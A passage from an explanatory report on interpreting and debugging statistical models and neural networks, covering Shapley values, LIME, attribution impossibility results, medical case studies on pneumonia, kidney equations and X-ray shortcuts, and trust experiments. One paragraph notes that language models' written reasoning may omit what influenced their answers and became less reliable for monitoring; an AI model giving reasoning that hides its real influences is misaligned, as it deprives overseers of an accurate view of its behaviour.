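where $\mu_j$ is the average of input $j$. Revealing input $i$ replaces $\beta_i \mu_i$ with $\beta_i x_i$. The change doesn't depend on which inputs came earlier, so every order gives the same result and the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \beta_i \,(x_i - \mu_i) .$$

Suppose the clinic's patients have an average age of 50 and an average weight of 80 kilograms. For a 60-year-old patient who weighs 90 kilograms, the regression predicts 147 mmHg, 8 above the average prediction of 139. Age accounts for $0.5 \times 10 = 5$ of the difference and weight for $0.3 \times 10 = 3$.

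If the inputs are correlated, the definition leaves open whether to use the correlation to estimate the inputs that haven't been revealed. Suppose a model predicts $0.5 \times \text{age}$ and ignores the number of years since a patient left school. The two inputs have the same spread and a correlation of 0.95, and a patient is 10 years above average on both. If the analyst uses the correlation, revealing the years since school first raises the expected age by 9.5 years and the prediction by 4.75, while revealing them last changes nothing. The years since school therefore get an average contribution of about 2.4 out of 5, although the model doesn't use them. The analyst can avoid this by varying each input independently, but then the calculation includes impossible combinations, such as patients who left school before they were born.

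### What the methods compute for a network

In a neural network, the effect credited to an input can depend on the order in which the inputs are added. An exact Shapley value averages over all the orders, which requires an expected prediction for every subset of the inputs, or about a billion subsets for 30 inputs. The popular method SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets, although faster exact calculations exist for some types of model.

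LIME creates many altered versions of the case, runs the network on them and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. A saliency map is a picture of the slope of the output with respect to each input, usually each pixel of an image. SmoothGrad averages the slopes over several noisy copies of the case. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the case, and multiplies each average by the difference between that input's value and its baseline value.

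The network with two hidden units from earlier in the report is small enough that we can compare these methods on it by hand. For positive inputs, it adds $x_2$ to the smaller of the two inputs, so its prediction for (5, 3) is 6.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, as in a saliency map | 0 | 2 |
| Linear fit to cases within about 0.5 of the original | 0.002 | 2.00 |
| Linear fit to cases within about 2 of the original | 0.24 | 1.76 |
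| Integrated Gradients, from a baseline of (0, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value, from a baseline of (0, 0) | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The linear fits are simplified versions of LIME that draw altered cases from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 2. The first three rows contain slopes and the last two contain shares of the prediction, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. But the methods give different answers even on whether $x_1$ matters. A small change in $x_1$ has no effect, while setting it to 0 would cut the prediction from 6 to 3. In a linear regression, all the slopes would equal the coefficients, and both methods with a baseline would give each variable's coefficient times its distance from the baseline.

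Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME's linear model also systematically gave a different value from the prediction it was supposed to explain. They require the explanation to match the prediction exactly and limit the number of inputs it uses. In their example, a customer's loan rate of 8% consists of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. Finding the best such explanation of a network is at least as hard as finding the best probabilistic set, but they minimise an error that is easier to work with and prove how much larger the error they care about can be. With five inputs and cases spread evenly over all possibilities, it can be up to 32 times as large. The factor approaches 1 if the cases stay close to the one being explained.

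### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether users can infer from attributions how a prediction would respond to a change in an input. Its main theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average or baseline prediction, and for which each input's attribution in an additive model depends only on that input's own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

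In the simplest case, age is the only input. Suppose two models both predict 147 mmHg at age 60 and have an average prediction of 139 mmHg. Near 60, the prediction rises with age in one model and falls in the other. Attributions have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so age gets +8 mmHg in both models, and nobody can tell from the attribution which model is which.

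The proof generalises this example. If a model is flexible enough to behave differently in different regions, as even modest networks are, one can keep its behaviour near the case the same and change its predictions elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. If a rule uses such attributions to tell whether a model's prediction rises or falls as a variable increases, the rates of correct answers it can guarantee for rising models and for falling models add up to at most 100%. A coin toss reaches the same total.

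Attributions could still work well on the networks people actually train, despite the theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on eight datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test cases. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and compared the change in the output with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at which direction raised the output and which inputs had a large effect. Slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

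A defender of attribution methods can reply that this experiment tests for a property that the definitions don't guarantee. Shapley values divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the variables, and the sign of a variable's share doesn't give the direction of its effect, even in a linear regression. A patient of 40 gets $0.5 \times (40 - 50) = -5$ for age, although each additional year raises the prediction. On this view, the disagreement in the table is also harmless, because a slope and a share of the difference are different quantities and both are correct.

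People can misread Shapley values even when the calculations are correct. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Values near zero don't support that conclusion. In a regression, for example, a patient of average age gets an attribution of zero for age whatever the coefficient is, but the reader can check the coefficient and avoid this mistake. A network has no such coefficient, and its attributions can also give weight to suppressor variables.

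Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. To learn whether a higher income would help an applicant, a bank can try 20 incomes and leave everything else unchanged. This gives a direct answer for one input, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together.

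## Finding and repairing errors in each kind of model

A model's predictions can be wrong because someone entered a wrong value, because the model lacks a curve or a variable or gives an input the wrong effect, or because someone uses it on cases unlike those in its data. These faults occur in both regression formulas and neural networks. In a formula, an analyst can often trace the fault to one term and correct only that term. This occasionally works in a network, as with the last bias of the aftershock network, but usually the analyst has to infer the fault from the network's behaviour and then retrain the network.

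### A wrong input value

Suppose a nurse at the clinic enters a weight of 800 kilograms instead of 80 for a 50-year-old patient. The formula $\hat{y} = 90 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.3\,x_2$ then predicts a blood pressure of 355 mmHg instead of 139. The prediction is the sum $90 + 25 + 240$, so the weight term is clearly at fault. A smaller mistake, such as 88 instead of 80, raises the prediction by only 2.4 mmHg, and nobody would notice it from the result. But anyone who learns of the mistake can calculate its effect by multiplying the 8-kilogram error by 0.3.

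In a network, the effect of a wrong value depends on the other inputs. The network with two hidden units adds $x_2$ to the smaller of its two inputs, so it predicts 6 for the inputs 5 and 3. If someone types 50 instead of 5, the prediction is still 6, but if they type 0.5, it falls to 3.5. The simplest way to find the effect is to correct the value and run the network again, which doesn't require understanding the hidden units.

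Mistakes that affect a whole column of data do more damage, because the fitting procedure adapts to them. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, found one in the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Their generalised additive model used 46 inputs, plus a few extra terms for pairs of inputs, to predict each patient's risk of death. The curve for heart rate showed high risk at very slow and very fast rates, but it was oddly almost flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute.

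The researchers found no recorded heart rates between 40 and 120 in the data. For 91% of patients the heart rate was 0, apparently because the hospitals entered 0 whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it. A logistic regression with a single coefficient for heart rate would treat these patients as if their hearts had stopped. An analyst can fix this by adding a yes-or-no input for "normal or not measured".

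A network trained on the same records would receive the same zeros, but it would have no heart-rate curve to make anyone suspicious. However, a simple chart of the recorded heart rates would have revealed the gap before anyone fitted either kind of model.

### Secret models

To check the effect of a wrong input, a person needs access to the model. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts and parole boards use to estimate someone's risk of committing another crime. Its developer treats the formula as a trade secret. In 2017 the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler described the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State with a good record of rehabilitation. A parole board denied him release after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found that one of the answers entered about him was wrong, but he couldn't find out how much it had affected his score.

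If COMPAS were a published regression, Rodríguez could have multiplied the error by its coefficient to find how much it changed his score. If it were a neural network he was allowed to run, he could have entered the correct answer and compared the new score with the original. The developer could have made that comparison for him whatever kind of model it was.

The obstacle was therefore secrecy, not opacity. Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking even a one-line formula. Publishing the weights of a large network doesn't remove its opacity, which is a problem for everyone, including the people who built it.

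### A missing curve

A formula can also be wrong because it uses a straight line for a curved relationship. Analysts check for this by plotting the residuals (observed minus predicted) against each input. Suppose the clinic measures many patients of the same weight at five ages and fits a straight line to the average blood pressures. The best-fitting line is $90 + 0.8 \times \text{age}$.

| Age | Average blood pressure | Prediction | Residual |
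|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 118 | 114 | +4 |
| 40 | 120 | 122 | −2 |
| 50 | 126 | 130 | −4 |
| 60 | 136 | 138 | −2 |
| 70 | 150 | 146 | +4 |

The line accounts for 92% of the variation in these averages, which is a good fit by the usual measure, but its residuals form a U when plotted against age. The line predicts too little for the youngest and oldest patients and too much for those in between. If the errors were random, the residuals would scatter around zero at every age.

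The correlation between these residuals and age is exactly zero, because least squares removes any straight-line trend. An analyst who calculated only the correlation would miss the problem, which is visible in the plot. The formula $118 + 0.02 \times (\text{age} - 30)^2$ fits all five averages exactly.

A generalised additive model finds such curves during fitting. In an earlier project on pneumonia, doctors had divided age and the other continuous inputs into ranges for a logistic regression. When Caruana and colleagues used these ranges in their own model, its AUC was about 0.01 lower than with fitted curves.

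Fitted curves can also contain details that need explaining. The risk of death in their model jumped at about age 67 and again at about 86. They suggest that the jump at 67 could be related to retirement, which may change patients' health insurance and how soon they see a doctor. The jump at 86 might mean that doctors treat the oldest patients differently, or it might be an artefact of the fitting. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which he says are almost always due to human behaviour or policy.

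Residual plots work equally well for a network, because they require only the predictions and the outcomes. A flexible network would probably have learned the curve in the clinic's data without help. But if a pattern remains in its residuals, the analyst can't correct it by adding a single term. The analyst can add hidden units, train for longer or collect more data at the affected ages, and then has to check that the retrained network hasn't become worse elsewhere.

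### A missing variable

A missing variable is harder to find than a curved relationship that the formula treats as a straight line. Suppose smoking raises blood pressure, but the formula for blood pressure leaves it out. If the clinic has recorded who smokes, the analyst can see that smokers' residuals are higher on average than other patients' and add smoking to the formula. If nobody has recorded smoking, its omission still makes the residuals larger, but a plot of them against the existing inputs may show no pattern.

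Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a way to tell the two problems apart. The analyst estimates the lowest error that any formula could achieve with the existing inputs. If the current formula has a much higher error, a better formula might help. If it is already close, only a new measurement can improve the predictions. Fudenberg and others proposed a measure of this in 2022, called completeness:

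$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive model} - \text{error of the formula}}{\text{error of a naive model} - \text{lowest possible error}} .$$

Suppose that patients of the same age in the clinic's data differ from their average with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, and that there are equally many patients at each age. Even the best possible prediction from age then has a mean squared error of $10^2 = 100$. A naive model that predicts the overall average of 130 for everyone has an error of 239.2, and the straight line has an error of 111.2. The completeness of the line is

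$$\frac{239.2 - 111.2}{239.2 - 100} \approx 0.92 .$$

Adding the curve raises completeness to 1. The remaining error of 100 comes from differences between patients of the same age, so no formula that uses only age can reduce it.

With one input, such as age, and many patients, the analyst can find the lowest possible error by averaging the outcomes at each age. With dozens of inputs, hardly any two patients are alike, so the analyst can train a neural network or another flexible model and use its error to estimate the lowest possible one. This can help the analyst improve a formula even if nobody can interpret the network. Liang cites several studies in which economic formulas did nearly as well as flexible models, for example at predicting how much money people would accept in place of a lottery ticket. These formulas probably weren't missing an important curve, although flexible models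 might find more with more data.

### The asthma effect in pneumonia models

A model can fit its data well and still be dangerous to use as intended. In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

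A less accurate method that produced readable rules revealed a problem. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that followed the prediction would have treated them as outpatients, without the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

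The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients or deleting asthma from the inputs. But they set the networks aside because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommended against admitting them.

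The project went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The regression had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one coefficient from negative to zero or positive.

About 11% of the patients in the 2015 dataset died, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1. Suppose the asthma coefficient is −0.5, an invented value. A patient with asthma whose risk would otherwise be average then has a predicted risk of about 7%. Changing the coefficient to 0 raises this to 11%, and changing it to +0.5 raises it to 17%, without altering the rest of the formula.

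The data can't show which of these numbers is right, because they contain few asthma patients who didn't receive intensive care, so a doctor has to supply the number from other knowledge. The same effect can also be spread across the coefficients of correlated inputs. Wheezing was another of the 46 inputs, so if an analyst deleted asthma and refitted the model, the wheezing coefficient might become more negative. Changing the asthma coefficient without refitting avoids this, but it doesn't correct any part of the effect already in the wheezing coefficient.

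The 2015 model also learned the asthma pattern. In addition, it predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers in the 1990s project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is the same as for asthma, since these patients may also receive earlier or more intensive care. They recommend investigating before editing the terms.

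### Could the researchers have tested the network instead?

Asthma was a named yes-or-no input, so the researchers could have run a network twice for each patient, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predictions. Doing this for all 46 inputs would probably have revealed the asthma pattern. Testing every pair of inputs would have taken 1,035 comparisons. A computer can easily make that many, but people would then have to examine them. Larger combinations soon become too numerous to test.

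Errors can also go unnoticed in readable models. Pregnancy isn't among the 46 inputs of the 2015 dataset, so no formula fitted to that data could have a pregnancy term. The pattern could appear only indirectly, for instance as an unusually low risk for young women. Even when a term is visible, people may not notice that it's wrong.

Whether the asthma term is wrong depends on the model's purpose. Caruana points out that the original model is correct for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under the care they normally receive. It needs repair only before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment. A reader inspecting a formula or a network can find this kind of fault only if they know what the prediction is for.

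### The race multiplier in the kidney equation

Sometimes people disagree about whether an effect belongs in a model, even though everyone can see it. Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter per minute. Measuring it directly requires a special test, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The equation that an American research collaboration published in 2009, one of those in *The Glomerular Filtration Rate*, a review of such methods, is

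$$\text{GFR} = 141 \times \min\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa}, 1\right)^{\alpha} \times \max\!\left(\tfrac{S}{\kappa}, 1\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018\ [\text{if female}] \times 1.159\ [\text{if Black}] .$$

$S$ is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. For men, $\kappa$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is −0.411, and for women they are 0.7 and −0.329. The result is in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres.

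The equation is a linear regression that predicts the logarithm of the GFR, so each factor corresponds to a coefficient. The factor 1.159, which *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* also gives, comes from a coefficient of about 0.148. The researchers included this factor because Black participants in earlier studies had higher creatinine levels on average than other participants with the same measured GFR.

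The multiplier can change a diagnosis. A GFR that stays below 60 indicates chronic kidney disease. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4, the equation estimates a GFR of 58 if his record doesn't list him as Black and 67 if it does.

Critics objected that race is a social category, not a biological one, and that a single multiplier ignores the differences among people within each group. Some hospitals stopped applying the multiplier. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared dropping the multiplier with refitting the whole equation without race. The equations were tested on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly, of whom 579 were Black.

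| Equation | Typical error for Black participants | Typical error for other participants | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Refitting divided the error more evenly between the groups but didn't reduce the difference between them. With all three equations, 85% to 90% of the estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value, which is acceptable for many clinical decisions.

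The size of the shift follows from the earlier rule for omitted inputs. Black participants made up 31.5% of the data used to fit the equation. If race were unrelated to the other inputs, leaving it out would add $0.315 \times 0.148 \approx 0.047$ to the intercept, which raises every estimate by about 5% compared with the 2009 equation without its multiplier. The estimate for the man of 50 would rise from 58 to about 61, and the published 2021 equation gives 61. When Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants in the data from 0% to 100%, the error in each group changed but the difference between the groups stayed the same.

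An error in either direction can harm patients. If the estimate is too low, doctors may diagnose kidney disease in someone who doesn't have it, or withhold drugs that the patient could safely take. If it is too high, they may miss the disease or prescribe drugs that are unsafe for people with poor kidney function. A lower estimate could also lead to earlier treatment for Black patients who do have the disease.

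Adding a measured variable worked better than either change to the race term. Cystatin C is another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, and its level is less closely related to race than creatinine's. Refitted equations with both substances had smaller errors in Black participants and a smaller difference between the groups. More than 90% of their estimates were within 30% of the measured value. A later review, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found an average error of 1.8 in both groups for such equations, although the figure for Black participants was much less certain.

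*Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended that all laboratories in the United States adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately. The European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without the multiplier, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. That equation is more accurate than the 2021 one for people who aren't Black, who make up a larger share of the population in Europe than in the United States.

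The choice affects Black Europeans considerably. In a multiethnic European study, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin had estimates 3 to 5 points above those of people of non-African descent with the multiplier, and about 9 to 10 points below without it. Comparing estimates can't show which is closer to the truth, which requires directly measured values like those in the American study.

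Because the equation was readable, people outside the original research group could identify the race term as the exact point in dispute, and researchers could calculate how removing it would affect each racial group. This didn't settle whether the equation should include race.

### Networks that detect race in medical images

Neural networks can contain information about race without having a term for it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from images such as chest X-rays, which human experts can't do. For chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.95 and 0.99 at the hospitals that supplied the training data, and between 0.96 and 0.98 at other hospitals. The study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), describes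 the experiments in detail.

The researchers first tested whether the networks were relying on known differences between the groups. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Bones tend to be denser in Black patients, so the researchers also dimmed the brightest parts of the images, where bone appears. The networks still predicted race with an AUC of about 0.95.

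They then tried to find the relevant part of the image. They divided each X-ray into nine squares and removed one square at a time, which made almost no difference. Networks that saw only one square often did nearly as well as those that saw the whole image, although the middle square of the bottom row gave an AUC of just 0.60. Saliency maps didn't highlight any consistent region. When they covered the areas the maps highlighted, the AUC stayed above 0.86.

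Banerjee and colleagues also filtered out the large shapes and left only fine texture. The networks still performed well on images so degraded that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. The researchers could not isolate the image features responsible. A combination of many weak differences could explain the result, but they couldn't identify such a combination.

Results vary between types of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race much less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and that these predictions did not transfer well to other institutions. The networks seemed to rely on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups in large datasets. This finding makes the chest X-ray result harder to generalise but doesn't explain it.

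A network's ability to detect race is a problem only if it affects the network's medical predictions. To investigate this, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to find disease, kept its hidden layers fixed and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. This test is a linear probe, so it can't show that the network uses information about race when making diagnoses, though Banerjee and colleagues think networks probably do.

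A hospital can check for harm directly by comparing the network's error rates for patients of different recorded races. This form of residual analysis works even if nobody knows how the network detects race. It requires a record of each patient's race, because a radiologist can't tell a patient's race from the image alone.

The network is harder to repair than the kidney equation, where anyone can delete the multiplier. No known part of an X-ray contains the information about race, and the researchers could suppress it only by degrading the images until they were useless for diagnosis. The researchers recommend training networks to produce equal results for different groups and having people monitor those results.

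Leaving race out of a regression doesn't guarantee that its predictions are unrelated to race. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. With a regression, an analyst can at least list the inputs that might reveal race and test each one.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason that won't hold when people use the model. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied neural networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the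 Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

A network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The difference in pneumonia rates explains much of the higher score. A model that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have an AUC of 0.861. Because this model gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai (roughly 92%) and the share of cases without pneumonia that come from the NIH (roughly 80%).

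The network could easily make this distinction. A separate network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it in more than 99.9% of the images from these two institutions. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, but most other parts of the image were also enough to identify the hospital.

The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is a misleading measure of how much worse the network became at reading X-rays. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, so its score of 0.815 in Indiana was at least as good as its score within either training hospital. The score of 0.931 was high because telling the two hospitals apart also raised it.

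A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the shortcut did harm. Zech and colleagues built several training sets, all with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
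| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the rates moved apart, the networks scored better at the training hospitals and worse in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the scores there are uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction. The difference at the training hospitals is much clearer.

If a regression had the hospital as an input, an analyst could see the shortcut in the hospital's coefficient and decide to leave the hospital out. With the original pneumonia rates, the odds of pneumonia were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, which would give a coefficient of about 3.8. The image network had no such input, so the researchers had to suspect that it was using the hospital and then test for that.

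Using data from one hospital doesn't necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell perfectly whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers discovered only later, by looking through the images themselves, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with the colours inverted.

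Other shortcuts come from medical treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray. A network that learns to look for the drain could miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The review *AI pitfalls and what not to do* also mentions models for detecting COVID-19 that learned which institution an image came from.

Once researchers have identified a shortcut, they can balance the training data, as in the first row of the table, or train the network not to use it. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, trained a network not to use the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Technicians often X-ray very ill patients from the front, because these patients can't stand with their chest against the detector, so the direction can become a shortcut.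 In adversarial training, a second model tries to guess the direction from the first model's output, and the first model is penalised when the guess is right. The resulting network did better on X-rays from outside hospitals than an ordinary network or networks corrected by earlier methods. The method works only for information that someone has already identified and labelled.

Examining a network's attention heads can sometimes reveal a shortcut before it causes errors, as it often did in the 2025 experiment with strings of parentheses. Sparse autoencoders can also help find possible shortcuts. But neither method finds everything a network has learned, so failing to find a shortcut isn't good evidence that there is none. Testing on data from several outside hospitals is still necessary.

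### Use outside the range of the data

A model can be accurate for the cases in its data and badly wrong for others. The clinic's straight line and its curve differ by at most 4 mmHg between ages 30 and 70. At age 100, the line predicts 170 mmHg and the curve predicts 216. At age 10, the line predicts 98 and the curve predicts 126, which is higher than the curve's prediction at age 30. A reader can find these problems by putting a few extreme ages into each formula.

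The standard error of a prediction also grows outside the range of the data. For a regression with age as its only input, it is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}} .$$

With 100 patients, an average age of 50, a standard deviation of 15 years and typical residuals of 12 mmHg, the standard error of the fitted line is 1.2 mmHg at age 50 and 4.2 mmHg at age 100. If the relationship is curved, even the larger figure understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a straight line.

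Two networks can give the same predictions throughout the data but different ones beyond it. The network with hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ and the alternative with $g_1$ and $g_2$ agree for all positive inputs, so no test with positive inputs could reveal a difference. But for the inputs −10 and 1, the original predicts 0 and the alternative predicts −9. A reader could find this difference from the equations of a network this small, but that isn't practical for a large one.

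In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the risk of death appeared to fall after age 100. The dataset had very few patients over 95, and the curve's error bars were wide there, so the researchers suspected that the fall wasn't real. Caruana later corrected the curve by requiring that it never fall with age, which left the model's other curves unchanged.

Risk can also follow a different pattern at ages missing from the data. The pneumonia dataset contained only adults, but a second dataset, on hospital readmission within 30 days, included infants. Babies under about two months old had a lower risk of readmission than most other patients, while those between three and 15 months had a slightly higher risk. Extending the curve for adults would not have predicted this.

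When the inputs are measured variables, an analyst can protect either kind of model by rejecting values outside the range of the training data. Impossible combinations, such as an age of 25 with 40 years since leaving school, can still get through. This check is almost useless for images, because every pixel in an X-ray from a new hospital can have an ordinary brightness even if the image as a whole is unlike any in the training data.

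### Tracing faults in language models

A language model's input is text, which can include instructions, a conversation and documents that other software has retrieved, rather than a short list of measured variables that engineers can check. When the model gives a wrong answer, engineers can start by changing one part of the request at a time and running it again. This is the same method as correcting a mistyped value in a simple statistical model and rerunning it, but a language model's answer may also vary by chance, so they have to run each version several times.

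Logs record what the system retrieved and which actions it took. If a model quotes an outdated price, the log may show that it read an old document. In that case the input was wrong, and replacing the document fixes the error. If the document was correct, the error more likely came from the instructions or the model itself.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an engineer can read it to look for the faulty step. But the model produces this text the same way as the rest of its output, so the reasoning may leave out information that affected the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that written reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring its models.

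Engineers can also look for the cause of an error by probing the model's activations or tracing its features. They can then test a suspected feature by changing it and seeing whether the error disappears.

Unlike the pneumonia researchers, who had a single number to correct for asthma, engineers rarely have one to correct in a neural network, even when they find the cause of an error. They can instead change the instructions, block certain outputs or train the model further on corrected examples. Further training changes many parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so they have to retest it on those tasks.

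## Whether a readable model earns better-placed trust

Seeing how a model works may make people trust it more, but someone who accepts every prediction will repeat all the model's mistakes. Trust is well placed when a person follows the model's predictions where they are right and rejects them where they are wrong.

### Measuring well-placed trust

If a model is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, a user who always follows it also gets 90 right. A more critical user who overrides half of the ten wrong predictions gains five cases. If that user also overrides 5% of the 90 correct predictions, they lose 4.5 cases and end up with 90.5. If they override 10% of the correct predictions, the total falls to 86. Because correct predictions are so much more common than errors, a user has to be very selective to improve on the model.

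*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments in which people make decisions with a model's help, lists the usual measures. Over-reliance means following a wrong prediction, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. For numerical predictions, researchers often use the weight of advice,

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|} ,$$

where $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. Someone who first estimates a price of \$600,000, sees a prediction of \$800,000 and settles on \$700,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The number shows how far the person moved towards the model, but not whether moving was a good idea.

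### Four experiments with apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether readable models lead to better decisions. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online, and registered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two of these facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients. The two-input formula was

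$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000 .$$

The two-input and eight-input formulas gave the same price to the nearest \$100,000 for every apartment but one. Apart from that one, the groups saw the same predictions, and only the presentation differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. A control group worked without a model.

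The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds \$350,000 for each bathroom no matter how small the apartment is, so it predicted about \$1.5 million. It would have predicted \$816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model. The fourth used only the two-input model. Half of its 800 participants saw a message pointing out that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

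The published test statistics and group sizes give the approximate size of each effect in standard deviations. For the first two rows of the table, these are standard deviations of participants' average scores.

| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's prediction: visible two-input formula against all others | 0.88 better | 0.98 better | Not measured | Not measured |
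| Following the model on typical apartments: visible two-input formula against hidden eight-input formula | 0.06 less | 0.06 less | 0.09 more | Not compared |
| Correcting the price of the apartment with three bathrooms: visible against hidden coefficients | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse | 0.01 worse | 0.37 worse without the message, no difference with it |

The visible two-input formula was by far the easiest to simulate. But people didn't follow it noticeably more than the hidden eight-input formula. Following it more would have helped them, because their own estimates of typical prices were less accurate than the model's. The differences in the second row could all be due to chance.

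Participants in the first experiment reported slightly more confidence in the visible two-input formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. But their estimates didn't reflect this, and the second experiment found no clear difference in reported confidence. Relabelling the hidden model as a "human expert" in the third experiment made no clear difference either.

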